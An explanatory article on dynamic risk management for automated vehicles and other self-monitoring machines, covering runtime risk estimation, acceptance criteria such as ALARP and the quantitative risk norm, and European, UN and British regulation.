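# Machines that monitor their own risk and keep it acceptable: how they would work and where they fail

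## What it means for a machine to monitor its own risk

Dynamic risk management is an approach to safety engineering in which a running machine estimates how dangerous its current operation is and changes its behaviour when the estimate passes a limit. Most of the work concerns automated road vehicles, but engineers have applied related ideas to aircraft, farm machinery and large computer installations.

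Take a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when rain starts and water blurs its forward camera. Suppose that in clear weather its software picks out a pedestrian at 60 metres, and that through the wet lens it manages only 20. The wet road also lengthens braking. If the tyres can now slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, and the brakes respond after half a second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. A pedestrian who first shows up at 20 metres is too close. From 40 km/h the car would need about 18 metres, which is enough. (The sensor and tyre figures are invented for the example.)

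The software first has to notice that the image has got worse. This is hard because a sharp picture of an empty street and a blurred picture of a street with someone in it can both produce the output "no pedestrian". It then has to estimate the camera's current range, how well the car can still brake, and how likely it is that somebody will step into this road. It has to compare the resulting risk with a limit people set beforehand. Then it has to act by slowing to 40 km/h, cleaning the lens, or pulling over if the view keeps getting worse.

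### The basic terms

Harm means injury to people or damage to things they value. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the machine that can lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is driving too fast for the camera's remaining range. Risk combines the expected frequency of a harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. Speeding this way is less risky on a deserted industrial road at night than outside a school in the afternoon. Residual risk is what remains after all protective measures are in place, and an acceptance criterion is the stated limit or rule people use to judge whether that remaining risk is tolerable.

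The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. A car's ODD may include light rain but not a cloudburst, so the car needs a way to tell the two apart. A learned component is a part that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as the neural network that detects pedestrians. Engineers can't check its rules line by line because nobody wrote them down. A fallback is what the machine does when it judges that normal operation is no longer safe enough. For an automated car, this usually means ending the trip in a stopped state called the "minimal risk condition".

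Engineers often call a machine of this kind self-aware, meaning only that it uses models of its own state, abilities and surroundings to guide its actions. *Embodied Self-Aware Computing Systems* (Hoffmann, Jantsch and Dutt, 2020) lists the ingredients, including a model of the machine's own body and behaviour, explicit goals, and the ability to compare actual with expected behaviour. A thermostat that logged its own failures and adjusted for them would have some of these. None of them implies that the machine experiences anything. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) sets aside the psychological meanings of "self" and defines two technical terms. Self-representation is the set of explicit internal models from which a system can infer its own state and assess its possible actions. Self-perception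 is the process of generating knowledge about that state from sensor data.

### Why the estimate has to happen during operation

In conventional safety engineering, engineers assess a machine's risks before it goes into use, and for some machines this works well. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that shields road workers on the hard shoulder of German motorways, following a lead vehicle at no more than 10 km/h. The project's hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. In one of the worst scenarios, the vehicle turns into moving traffic with its steering at full lock. This received the strictest of the car industry's four integrity levels because the crash could kill, the vehicle spends most of its time where it could happen, and other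 drivers could hardly avoid it. Limiting the left steering angle to 3 degrees slows the sideways drift and gives those drivers a better chance of avoiding a crash, which lowers the classification by two levels. A further requirement, to keep a safe distance from the lane marking, is meant to remove the hazard altogether. If anything goes wrong, the vehicle can stop, which is always safe at that speed and in that place.

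A car in ordinary traffic has no such universal remedy, and it can meet far more combinations of weather, road and behaviour than any analysis can list. Designers therefore usually assume the worst. In the rain example, a designer who cannot rely on the car to detect when its camera is impaired has to choose one speed for the street. At 40 km/h the car is needlessly slow on every dry day, while at 50 it is dangerous whenever the lens is wet.

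Rasmus Adler, who manages a research project on the subject at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE, complains in Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles fast and safe* that calculating for worst cases reduces the vehicle's speed. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) give the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that includes a safe sideways distance between cars. Engineers fix its parameters during development. Human drivers break the resulting rules quite often without crashing, so a car that always obeys them may be cautious in ways that don't improve safety and may even reduce it.

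Worst-case design can also fail by leaving the machine unprepared for a case its designers did not think of. In 2017 Volvo began testing automated driving in Australia with a system trained to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* reports that the system could not handle kangaroos. The kangaroo is a harder case for self-monitoring than the rain. Designers know about rain and can build a check for it, but a car encountering its first kangaroo would have to detect that its predictions were no longer reliable without a check designed for that case.

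Some unknowns, though, become quite easy to resolve once the machine is running. Schneider and colleagues describe a round baler that takes over the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know which tractor a farmer will hitch to it, or how dependably that tractor carries out steering commands. When the two machines are connected, the tractor can transmit its guarantees, and the baler can set its maximum speed accordingly. Schneider and colleagues argue from cases like this that part of the safety assessment should move into operation, when many uncertainties left open during development could be settled.

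In 2020, Nolte and colleagues considered and rejected the alternative of duplicating everything in the car. A car with two independent sets of sensors, computers, algorithms and brakes could lose any one part and carry on as before, with little need for a model of its own weaknesses. They rejected this design partly because of its cost and partly because physics limits what any sensor can do. Rain that impairs one camera, for example, also impairs a second. They also point out that a fully redundant car would still have to know whether it was inside its ODD. The boundaries of an ODD are uncertain because they rest on assumptions about an open world in which almost anything can happen, so the car has to estimate how close it is to them.

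### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

Most designs for such a machine borrow their structure from a proposal for managing computers. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) divides a self-managing system into a managed element, which does the useful work, and an autonomic manager, which supervises it. The manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), all of which use a shared store of knowledge. Engineers call this arrangement MAPE-K.

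In the car, the driving software is the managed element. The monitoring step measures image sharpness, wheel slip and the traffic ahead. The analysis step uses these readings to judge the risk. For instance, if the camera can see 20 metres ahead but the car needs 26 metres to stop, the risk is above the limit. The planning step compares the available responses and picks one, such as slowing to 40 km/h. The execution step sends the new speed to the driving software. The cycle then repeats, and the next round of monitoring shows whether slowing down was enough.

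The knowledge store holds the models the loop uses: how the car brakes on different surfaces, how far the camera can see at different degrees of blur, and what the limit is. An error there is a particular problem because every step of the loop can still run exactly as designed. For example, if the table relating blur to detection range overstates the range, the car will drive too fast.

Kephart and Chess were concerned with the cost of running data centres. In their main example, a company upgrades its accounting system, tests find faulty output in three of the five new modules, and the system goes back to the old version while it looks for the cause. A car travelling at 50 km/h can't go back to an earlier state, so it has to find a safe way forward from its current position, and every option, including stopping, carries some risk.

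This may be part of why the loop is used much more often for other purposes than for risk. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, cites a large survey showing that industry widely applies the underlying principles. But in the research she reviews, most systems choose between adaptations by their expected benefit, some also count the cost of making the change, and very few estimate risk.

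Engineers also disagree about how much the loop should be able to do. In one design that Nolte and colleagues discuss, a supervising channel watches the normal driving functions and switches to a reduced version of them when something fails. They object that this switch leaves little room for tactical responses, such as continuing the journey but avoiding lane changes after a rear sensor fails. But tactical decisions can take seconds, and some failures need a much faster response. They conclude that a car needs planning that takes its remaining abilities into account, and may also need a separate fast fallback beneath it.

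### Capability, situation and control

Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE adapted the loop to safety by splitting the analysis in two. *Capability assessment* continuously estimates what the machine can still do safely, given its own health and the conditions around it. *Situation risk assessment* continuously estimates how likely and how severe harm is in the present situation. *Risk control* uses both results to plan a response, adjusting values such as speed or following distance that the designers would otherwise fix in advance. In the rain, capability assessment gives the 20-metre camera range and the 26-metre stopping distance, situation risk assessment gives the chance that a pedestrian will appear, and risk control sets the speed.

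The reason for separating the two estimates is that a fault has no fixed risk. Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with an automated car that has lost its view to the rear as it reaches a junction. It wants to go straight on and can see every arm of the junction, so the loss hardly matters. If the same car wanted to change lanes, it would matter a great deal. They put the point in terms of sets. Let *A* be all the actions the car could take by design, *A*<sub>env</sub> those that the surroundings permit, and *A*<sub>int</sub> those that the car's own condition permits. The admissible actions are the ones in both:

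*A*<sub>adm</sub> = *A*<sub>env</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>int</sub>

They assume that this overlap is generally not empty. That may not hold for a car that loses all its cameras on a fast road, so designers have to plan for that case in advance.

The car's capability and the risk of its situation are harder to assess separately in practice than in theory. A blurred camera lowers the car's estimated capability and also makes the estimate of the situation less certain, which a cautious system will treat as higher risk. The same blur could then be counted twice. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the two assessments may overlap here and say that designers must partition them carefully.

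Capability assessment is also easier to verify than situation risk assessment. It can use simple yes-or-no conditions that experts check in advance, such as "if the tractor guarantees this, the baler can guarantee that". Situation risk assessment may need learned models to predict what other people will do, and Schneider and colleagues call it an open question whether safety measures for such models can ever be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore use a conventional protective layer, simple enough to verify, as the final safeguard and hope that it will rarely be needed.

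Their stated goal for dynamic risk management is better performance, because a machine that assesses its current situation can drop some of the caution that worst-case design imposes. That is a real gain, but it makes the accuracy of the risk estimate more important. If the estimate is too low, the machine gives up a safety margin that worst-case design would have kept.

### Where the idea came from

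Calls for automated vehicles to monitor themselves go back more than three decades. Markus Maurer made an early and influential one in his German dissertation, *Flexible Automatisierung von Straßenfahrzeugen mit Rechnersehen*, which set out an overall design for automating road vehicles with computer vision. Maurer argued that a vehicle needs "a model of itself in order to react responsibly". The model covered the vehicle's shape, how it moves, and the hardware and running processes of its computers.

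IBM proposed a similar idea to solve a different problem. Its 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic computing*, warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer and proposed that the systems manage themselves, just as the nervous system regulates heartbeat without conscious attention. IBM said explicitly that this did not require "sentient machines".

Wardziński's *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008) describes two options for safety engineers. They can identify dangerous sequences of events in advance and design barriers against them, or they can build a vehicle that assesses the risk of each possible action while operating and selects the safest. *Self-Aware Vehicles* (2016), by Gregory, Leonard and Scotti at NASA, extended the second approach to aircraft and spacecraft. It added that a self-aware craft should predict its future capabilities and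 decide, under uncertainty, whether it can still complete its mission or should change it.

In Germany, Trapp and two colleagues proposed in 2018 to make systems "safety-aware" and worked out the idea for a single car. Weiss and Trapp argued in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. Maurer had meanwhile moved to Braunschweig. His group there developed the vehicle's model of itself into ability graphs, which record how each driving ability depends on others, and then into the definitions of self-representation and self-perception given above.

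### Research programme and product

Dynamic risk management as a complete system is still a research programme. Schneider and colleagues call it a "vision" and say that work on integrating the parts is only beginning. The parts themselves are more developed. Schneider and colleagues' institute has worked for more than ten years on the conditional guarantees that the baler example relies on, and has a proof of concept for situation risk assessment. Demonstrations of the whole loop have been modest. One that Nolte and colleagues review was a simple simulation in which the system controlled only the car's speed.

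Individual self-checks, on the other hand, are already in millions of cars. Tesla began moving its driver-assistance software to cameras alone in mid-2021, and with that change it introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The fallback is a human driver, who has to be warned in time. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a March report by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla developed an improved detector, which by the company's own analysis might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

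The investigation is still open, with no final finding of a defect. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), similar to the rain example but with a focus on timing. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to keep driving, and how long the driver waits for an alert. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise.

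New United Nations rules for automated driving require a different sort of monitoring. Manufacturers must track and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data, as UN News (2026) reported in June. People outside the car can use these records to check it, but this monitoring works over months and across whole fleets, which is too slow to help the car with the wet lens in the second and a half or so before it reaches the pedestrian.

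## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides

The car with the wet lens slows down because its estimated risk is above a limit. Somebody has to choose that limit in advance, but designers of self-monitoring machines have often left the choice open. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) reviewed several proposals for cars that assess risk as they drive, including the one by Trapp and colleagues, and objected that the proposals lack "a clear goal for what a safe system is".

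### The safest option and an acceptable one

At any moment, a machine can aim either to minimise its risk or to keep it below a stated limit. These aims lead to different behaviour, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose all of a car's cameras fail while it is doing 110 km/h on a motorway. Braking in its lane carries a 1 in 500 chance of seriously injuring someone, and steering blind to the hard shoulder carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. The car should head for the shoulder, but even that risk is unacceptable, because nobody would license a car that regularly took a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. The limit on risk therefore has to be applied earlier, by keeping the car off the motorway unless it can cope with losing its cameras.

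The opposite case is more common. On a dry, empty street, 30 km/h is safer than 50, 10 is safer than 30, and staying parked is safest, so a car that always minimised risk would never drive. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that overly cautious behaviour sacrifices the mobility people want from a car. Developers can therefore reduce the car's risk to a tolerable level but can never eliminate it. Once the risk is within the set limit, the car can stop searching for a safer option.

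A machine needs a risk limit to determine whether it may carry on, and it needs to minimise risk when none of its options meets that limit. The usual vocabulary slightly obscures the difference between these aims. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) describes the minimal risk condition as one that "reduces the risk of a crash". A car stopped in the fast lane at night could fit that description if every alternative was worse, even though its remaining risk could still be far above any sensible limit.

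### Limits based on cost, comparison and mortality

British law on workplace safety obliges employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In 1949, in a case about a miner killed by the collapse of an underground roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a better lens washer costs £50 per car, and a government values preventing one death at £2 million. If the washer prevents one death for every 50,000 cars, each death prevented costs £2.5 million. That is more than the valuation, but not grossly more, so the manufacturer should fit the washer. If it prevents one death for every million cars, the cost is £50 million per death prevented, and the manufacturer may leave it out.

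ALARP gives operators a reason to keep improving a machine that is already fairly safe. On its own, it would also allow a dangerous machine that is expensive to improve, so British regulators set a maximum risk as well, which for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. ALARP is also awkward to apply while driving. Suppose slowing down would delay one passenger by ten seconds and cut the chance of a death by one in a billion. At £2 million per death, the reduction is worth a fifth of a penny. At £10 an hour, the passenger's time is worth nearly three pence, about fourteen times as much. Whether that is "grossly disproportionate" is a matter of judgement that the car's measurements can't settle.

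French railway engineers use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), or GAMAB, which requires a new transport system to be, overall, at least as safe as any equivalent system already in service. A new metro can therefore be worse than the old one in one respect if it makes up for this in another. GAMAB replaces the argument about what a life is worth with an argument about which system to use for comparison. A driverless shuttle compares well with private cars but much less well with buses, which are far safer for their passengers. The required level of safety can also keep rising, because the first good robotaxi fleet becomes the existing system that the next one has to match.

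Another criterion, minimum endogenous mortality, is based on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. Engineers put that rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. They assume that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems, so any one system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. For somebody who rides in automated cars for 400 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours.

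The criterion is attractive because it gives everybody the same protection, however bad existing transport may be. But the twentieth is a convention, and child mortality in rich countries has fallen since engineers adopted the figure, so it is unclear whether the limit should fall too. The criterion is also hard to apply to a single car. A pedestrian in a city meets thousands of vehicles a year. The limit covers the sum of the risks from all of them, and a single car has no information about how much of it the others have already used.

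For automated driving, the most influential criterion has been a positive risk balance, which means that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers do. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government made this a condition for licensing them. The reasoning is hard to dispute as far as it goes, since more people die if a car that would prevent deaths is banned. But the balance counts only total harm, which can fall even as the risk to one group rises. Suppose that over some distance human drivers kill ten people, seven of them in cars and three on foot, and that automated cars over the same distance kill two in cars and six on foot. Total deaths fall from ten to eight, but pedestrian deaths double.

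The choice of human benchmark for self-driving cars also matters, because the average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A sober driver in a new car who switches to a machine slightly better than that average may well be less safe. Whichever benchmark is used, showing that the machine beats it takes an enormous amount of driving, because deaths are rare per kilometre.

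### A separate budget for each severity

Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated driving, wanted a criterion that engineers could use in design. They start from a flaw in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Engineers who follow it rate each dangerous event partly by exposure, meaning how often the car will be in the relevant situation.

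If a fault limits a human-driven car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, traffic statistics can show how often drivers need to brake harder than that. An automated car that detects the fault can leave longer gaps. If its designers have already programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will very rarely need more than 4. Its exposure to situations where the fault is dangerous then results from its design, so a safety argument for that design is circular if it takes exposure as given.

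Their alternative, the quantitative risk norm, avoids listing situations. It sorts consequences into classes by severity, for example light injury, moderate injury and death, and gives each class a budget, which is the greatest frequency at which such consequences may occur. Engineers then sort everything that can go wrong into incident types, such as a collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h. For every class *j*, the contributions of all the incident types *k* must add up to less than the budget:

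Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*jk*</sub> < *F*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *f*<sub>*jk*</sub> is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequences in class *j*, and *F*<sub>*j*</sub> is the budget for that class.

Suppose the budget for moderate injuries is 10 per 100 million hours, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at under 10 km/h happen 20 times in that period. In the illustration that Warg and colleagues use, 30% of such collisions cause moderate injuries and the rest cause light ones, so they contribute 6 moderate injuries. If faster collisions contribute another 5, the total is 11 and the design fails. The engineers can reduce the slow collisions to 16, which lowers their contribution to 4.8 and the total to 9.8, or they can reduce the faster ones. Either way, the result is a safety goal that sets a maximum frequency for that type of collision.

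The norm covers more than injuries. Passing within a metre of a pedestrian at over 10 km/h also has a budget, because it is frightening and may make the pedestrian jump into the path of something else. Because every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type, engineers can argue that their list of goals is complete, which nobody can do for a list of traffic situations.

Warg and colleagues expect resistance to a document that says outright how many people a product may kill per hour of operation. They reply that existing standards give the same permission less visibly. They decline to supply the numbers and call what is safe enough an open question. Society and customers set a political upper limit on the risk, and the safety claim should also not contradict what industry and science regard as the state of the art. The norm seems to me the clearest of these proposals for keeping risk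 within a limit, but it depends on somebody else choosing the budgets.

### From a fleet average to a single moment

The risk budgets apply to all driving within the car's operational design domain. Minimum endogenous mortality is a yearly figure, and a positive risk balance covers all of a fleet's driving. But a car deciding whether to continue through a snowstorm needs a risk budget for the next few seconds.

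Suppose the target is at most 1 serious injury per 10 million hours. In 99% of hours the machine runs at 2 per 100 million. In the remaining 1%, which might be heavy snow at night, it runs at 5 per million. Over 100 million hours of driving, the figures work out like this:

| | Hours | Risk per hour | Expected serious injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy hours | 99 million | 2 in 100 million | about 2 |
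| Hard hours | 1 million | 5 in a million | 5 |
| All hours | 100 million | about 7 in 100 million | about 7 |

The target would allow 10 injuries, so the fleet meets it. But in the hard hours, which make up 1% of the driving, the risk is 50 times the target, and those hours produce more than two-thirds of the injuries.

One remedy is to apply the target to every moment, but this could make the roads more dangerous. The machine would halt in the hard hours, and injuries would fall from 7 to about 2 if nobody made those journeys in some other way. But if people drove themselves, and human drivers in heavy snow caused 8 injuries per million, the hard hours would produce 8 injuries instead of the machine's 5, and the total would rise from 7 to 10.

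A cap on each moment also favours a badly informed machine. A car that can't tell hard hours from easy ones will at best estimate the average risk, 7 in 100 million, for every hour it drives. That is under the cap, so the car keeps driving through snow at 50 times the target risk. If engineers improve its sensors enough to tell the difference, the same cap stops it. Whoever sets the cap therefore also has to require that the machine can tell dangerous moments from safe ones.

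Dividing the target evenly over shorter periods makes little sense. One injury per 10 million hours is about 3 per 100 billion seconds. Suppose crossing a junction takes five seconds and carries a 1 in a billion risk of injury, about seven times the even share for those five seconds. A car could cross twenty such junctions in an hour and use only a fifth of its hourly allowance, but a strict cap per second would prevent it from crossing even one.

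Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the target as an average and adding a higher ceiling on the risk over any short period. If the ceiling is equivalent to 1 in a million per hour, the risk at the junction is acceptable, but the risk in snow is five times the ceiling, so the car has to slow down a great deal or stay off the road. People have to choose the ceiling too, because the average doesn't determine it.

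Whoever sets the risk limit also has to choose its unit, such as risk per hour or risk per trip. On a 10-kilometre road, a car that slows from 50 to 25 km/h takes 24 minutes instead of 12. If slowing down halves the risk per hour, the risk of the whole trip stays the same. Slowing down would then help the car meet an hourly limit but not a per-trip limit.

### Who bears the risk

Some people, such as those who live where it snows or who walk along roads without pavements, are more exposed to difficult driving conditions. A passenger chooses to ride in the car and benefits from arriving sooner, while a pedestrian on the same street has not made that choice and gains nothing when the car goes faster. In the rain example, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h delays the passenger but protects a stranger.

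EU rules deal with part of this. Under the 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle may not give the people inside it priority over those outside. When a risk to life is unavoidable, it also may not weigh people by personal characteristics. These provisions concern emergencies, but a car's ordinary design can also distribute harm unevenly. Warg and colleagues consider a manufacturer that finds collisions with children harder to prevent than collisions with adults. It could keep deaths well below the human level even if everyone killed were a child, which they say would hardly be acceptable. A ban on weighing people in an emergency wouldn't prevent this, because the car might harm more children without ever comparing a child with an adult, for example by detecting children later.

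Manufacturers can set a separate risk budget for children, as long as the car can act on the distinction. Warg and colleagues give pedestrians with haemophilia as a counterexample. A collision is more dangerous for them, but no camera can identify them, so a separate budget would be useless.

Weighing deaths against injuries also requires a value judgement. Suppose that over 100 million hours design A causes 1 death and 20 serious injuries, while design B causes 2 deaths and 5 serious injuries. If one death counts as much as 10 serious injuries, A scores 30 and B scores 25, so B is better. If one death counts as much as 20, A scores 40 and B scores 45, so A is better. The risk norm avoids a single weighting by giving deaths and serious injuries separate budgets, but whoever sets the budgets must still judge how much each matters. If the budgets are 1.5 deaths and 25 serious injuries, A passes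 and B fails.

A machine cannot derive these choices from data. It could learn from recordings how much risk human drivers take, including the risk they impose on others when they are in a hurry, but the recordings would not show that the others agreed. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of acceptance criteria as a matter for society to negotiate and leave it outside their engineering method. Nolte and colleagues add that the public accepts some risks if it sees enough benefit, and that acceptance can depend on how professionals talk about the risks.

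Opinion surveys give a rough idea of where such a negotiation might start. Consumer Reports (2026) describes a December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults in which 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars and 3% wanted looser ones. A machine that only matched human drivers might therefore disappoint many people. The question concerned vehicle standards in general, though, so engineers can't tell from the answers how much stricter to be.

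### From a limit to rules of behaviour

Once people have agreed on a risk limit, engineers must turn it into instructions that a car can follow. Salem and colleagues find that ISO 26262 offers little help. Under the standard, engineers rate a dangerous event by its severity, exposure and how well people could control it, then look up an integrity level and apply the measures prescribed for it. The standard doesn't specify the acceptance criteria behind the levels or how much the measures should reduce risk.

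This was good enough for driver assistance because the driver could overrule the system, or the system stepped in only where no human could have coped. Human ability therefore served as a stand-in for the accepted level of risk, which it can't do when there is no driver.

Salem and colleagues propose that engineers record the possible harm from each dangerous event, its severity and its probability, and compare the result with the acceptance criterion. For each safety measure, the engineers would then assess how much risk it removes when it works and, separately, how likely it is to work, whereas ISO 26262 merges these two assessments.

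The separation is useful when the measure is a rule of behaviour. Suppose the car in the snow gets a rule to slow down whenever its cameras can't see as far as its stopping distance. The rule removes 90% of the risk when it operates, and it operates in 95% of the cases where it should, so it removes 85.5% overall. That reduces the risk in the hard hours from 5 in a million to about 7 in 10 million, still seven times the target. Making the rule perfectly reliable would only reduce the risk to 5 in 10 million. The engineers can therefore see that more work on reliability won't be enough and that the car needs a different rule or a second measure.

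Salem and colleagues apply their method to specifying safe behaviour in an example scenario. They also take up an argument by the transport researcher Noah Goodall about conflicting rules. On a narrow street, a car may be unable to obey both "keep clear of cyclists" and "never cross the centre line". Written rules expose this conflict without resolving it. Comparing the risks always produces a recommendation, perhaps to wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is empty. But it does so even when the car's risk estimates are poor, so the strength of the argument depends on the quality of those estimates.

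### What the law asks for

Nolte and colleagues reviewed how European regulations use the words "safety" and "risk". They distinguish an absolute notion of safety, which tolerates no risk, from a relative one, which tolerates sufficiently low risk. UN and EU rules use the relative notion, since they are based on the absence of "unreasonable" risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does too, and the reviewers found it the most consistent, although it defines neither "safety" nor "risk". Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving does not use either notion consistently, and the reviewers warn that manufacturers may need court cases to find out which one applies. The difference matters for a self-monitoring car because it could meet an absolute limit only by not driving.

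The 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The word "overall" seems to permit averaging, while "situations" suggests comparing risk in similar situations, and the definition doesn't specify how narrowly to define those situations. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art.

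A footnote gives an indicative figure of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day, or 36.5 million hours a year, would cause between three and four deaths annually. The figure is an aggregate and doesn't limit the risk at any single moment. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these lead to no unreasonable risk.

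When the European Commission amended the rules in March 2026, it added a stricter test for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires such a car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving. This nearly absolute standard is feasible because the car may not exceed 30 km/h and operates in parking areas, where it can nearly always stop in time.

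The UN rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The second requirement is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep. But accident statistics don't record how careful each driver was, so nobody can look up the injury rate of careful drivers.

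The UN's working group has left this to manufacturers. A proposed amendment to its guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have them explain how they apply the idea, with no approach presumed better than another. They could model a reference driver or specify the behaviour expected of one. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the working group's co-chair told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on audits, monitoring and the safety case than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

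Consumer Reports objected to the draft, arguing that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria and that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. This danger is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under European type approval, an authority examines the safety case before the car goes on sale, but it still judges criteria that the manufacturer chose.

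The UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two versions with different legal effects. One is a UN Regulation, which can be applied by countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and Britain. As of December 2026, it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this version.

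The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, also involves the United States and China. It doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it can't do this has to notify the forum in writing and give its reasons.

Britain takes its safety benchmark for automated vehicles from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal standard for judging drivers. Under the 2024 Act, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. A car that drove carefully but confused everyone around it could meet the first aim without meeting the second.

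The government published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026. It covers vehicle control, hazard anticipation, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. A self-monitoring machine has to keep these two goals separate. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a provider can't use a low overall risk to justify an unacceptable risk from one hazard. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

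Article 9 doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. EU lawmakers left those to vehicle regulation and told the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. Article 9 can therefore apply to the software that controls a junction's traffic lights, while the 2022 regulation's comparison with manual driving applies to a driverless car waiting there.

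## Monitoring the machine's own condition and abilities

To stay within the risk limit people have set, a car needs an up-to-date estimate of what it can still do, because a speed that is acceptably safe with a clean camera may be too risky with a wet one. Engineers usually start with checks on individual parts.

### From faults to manoeuvres

Many of these checks are simple. Software can compare the sharpness of a camera image with its usual value. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so software can flag it as blocked if many pulses bounce back from a few centimetres away. Software can also detect a worn steering motor by comparing the angle ordered with the angle the wheels reached. *HALO* (2025) describes such a system on a full-size driverless racing car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge. Its designers first analysed how the perception, planning, control and communication software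 could fail and how serious each failure would be. They then built monitors for faults in the software modules, the data and the car's behaviour.

A list of faults doesn't show which manoeuvres remain safe. In the junction example from 2020, Nolte and colleagues compare the car that has lost its rear view with one that has no view to its left. Both want to go straight on, and a fault list would show one blind side for each. The first car can cross, although it should avoid braking hard because someone may be close behind. The only safe option for the second is to stop, because it has no view of one arm of the junction.

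The car needs models of itself to choose a manoeuvre after a fault. Nolte and colleagues' taxonomy of these models covers the car's shape, how it moves (including any limits on steering or acceleration caused by a fault), how its hardware and software parts depend on one another, how well it can perform each driving function, and technical requirements such as deadlines for the control software. They exclude the operational design domain (ODD), which they treat as a separate concept that governs the whole design. They also exclude the car's goals, so the self-model records what the car can't detect, and a later step determines whether that matters for the trip.

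### Ability graphs

In their 2017 paper on the hard-shoulder vehicle, Nolte and colleagues define a skill as an activity a system must carry out to reach its goals, and an ability as how well the system can do it, given its own condition and the current situation. For the skill "keep in lane", one ability is keeping within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre at 80 km/h in light rain.

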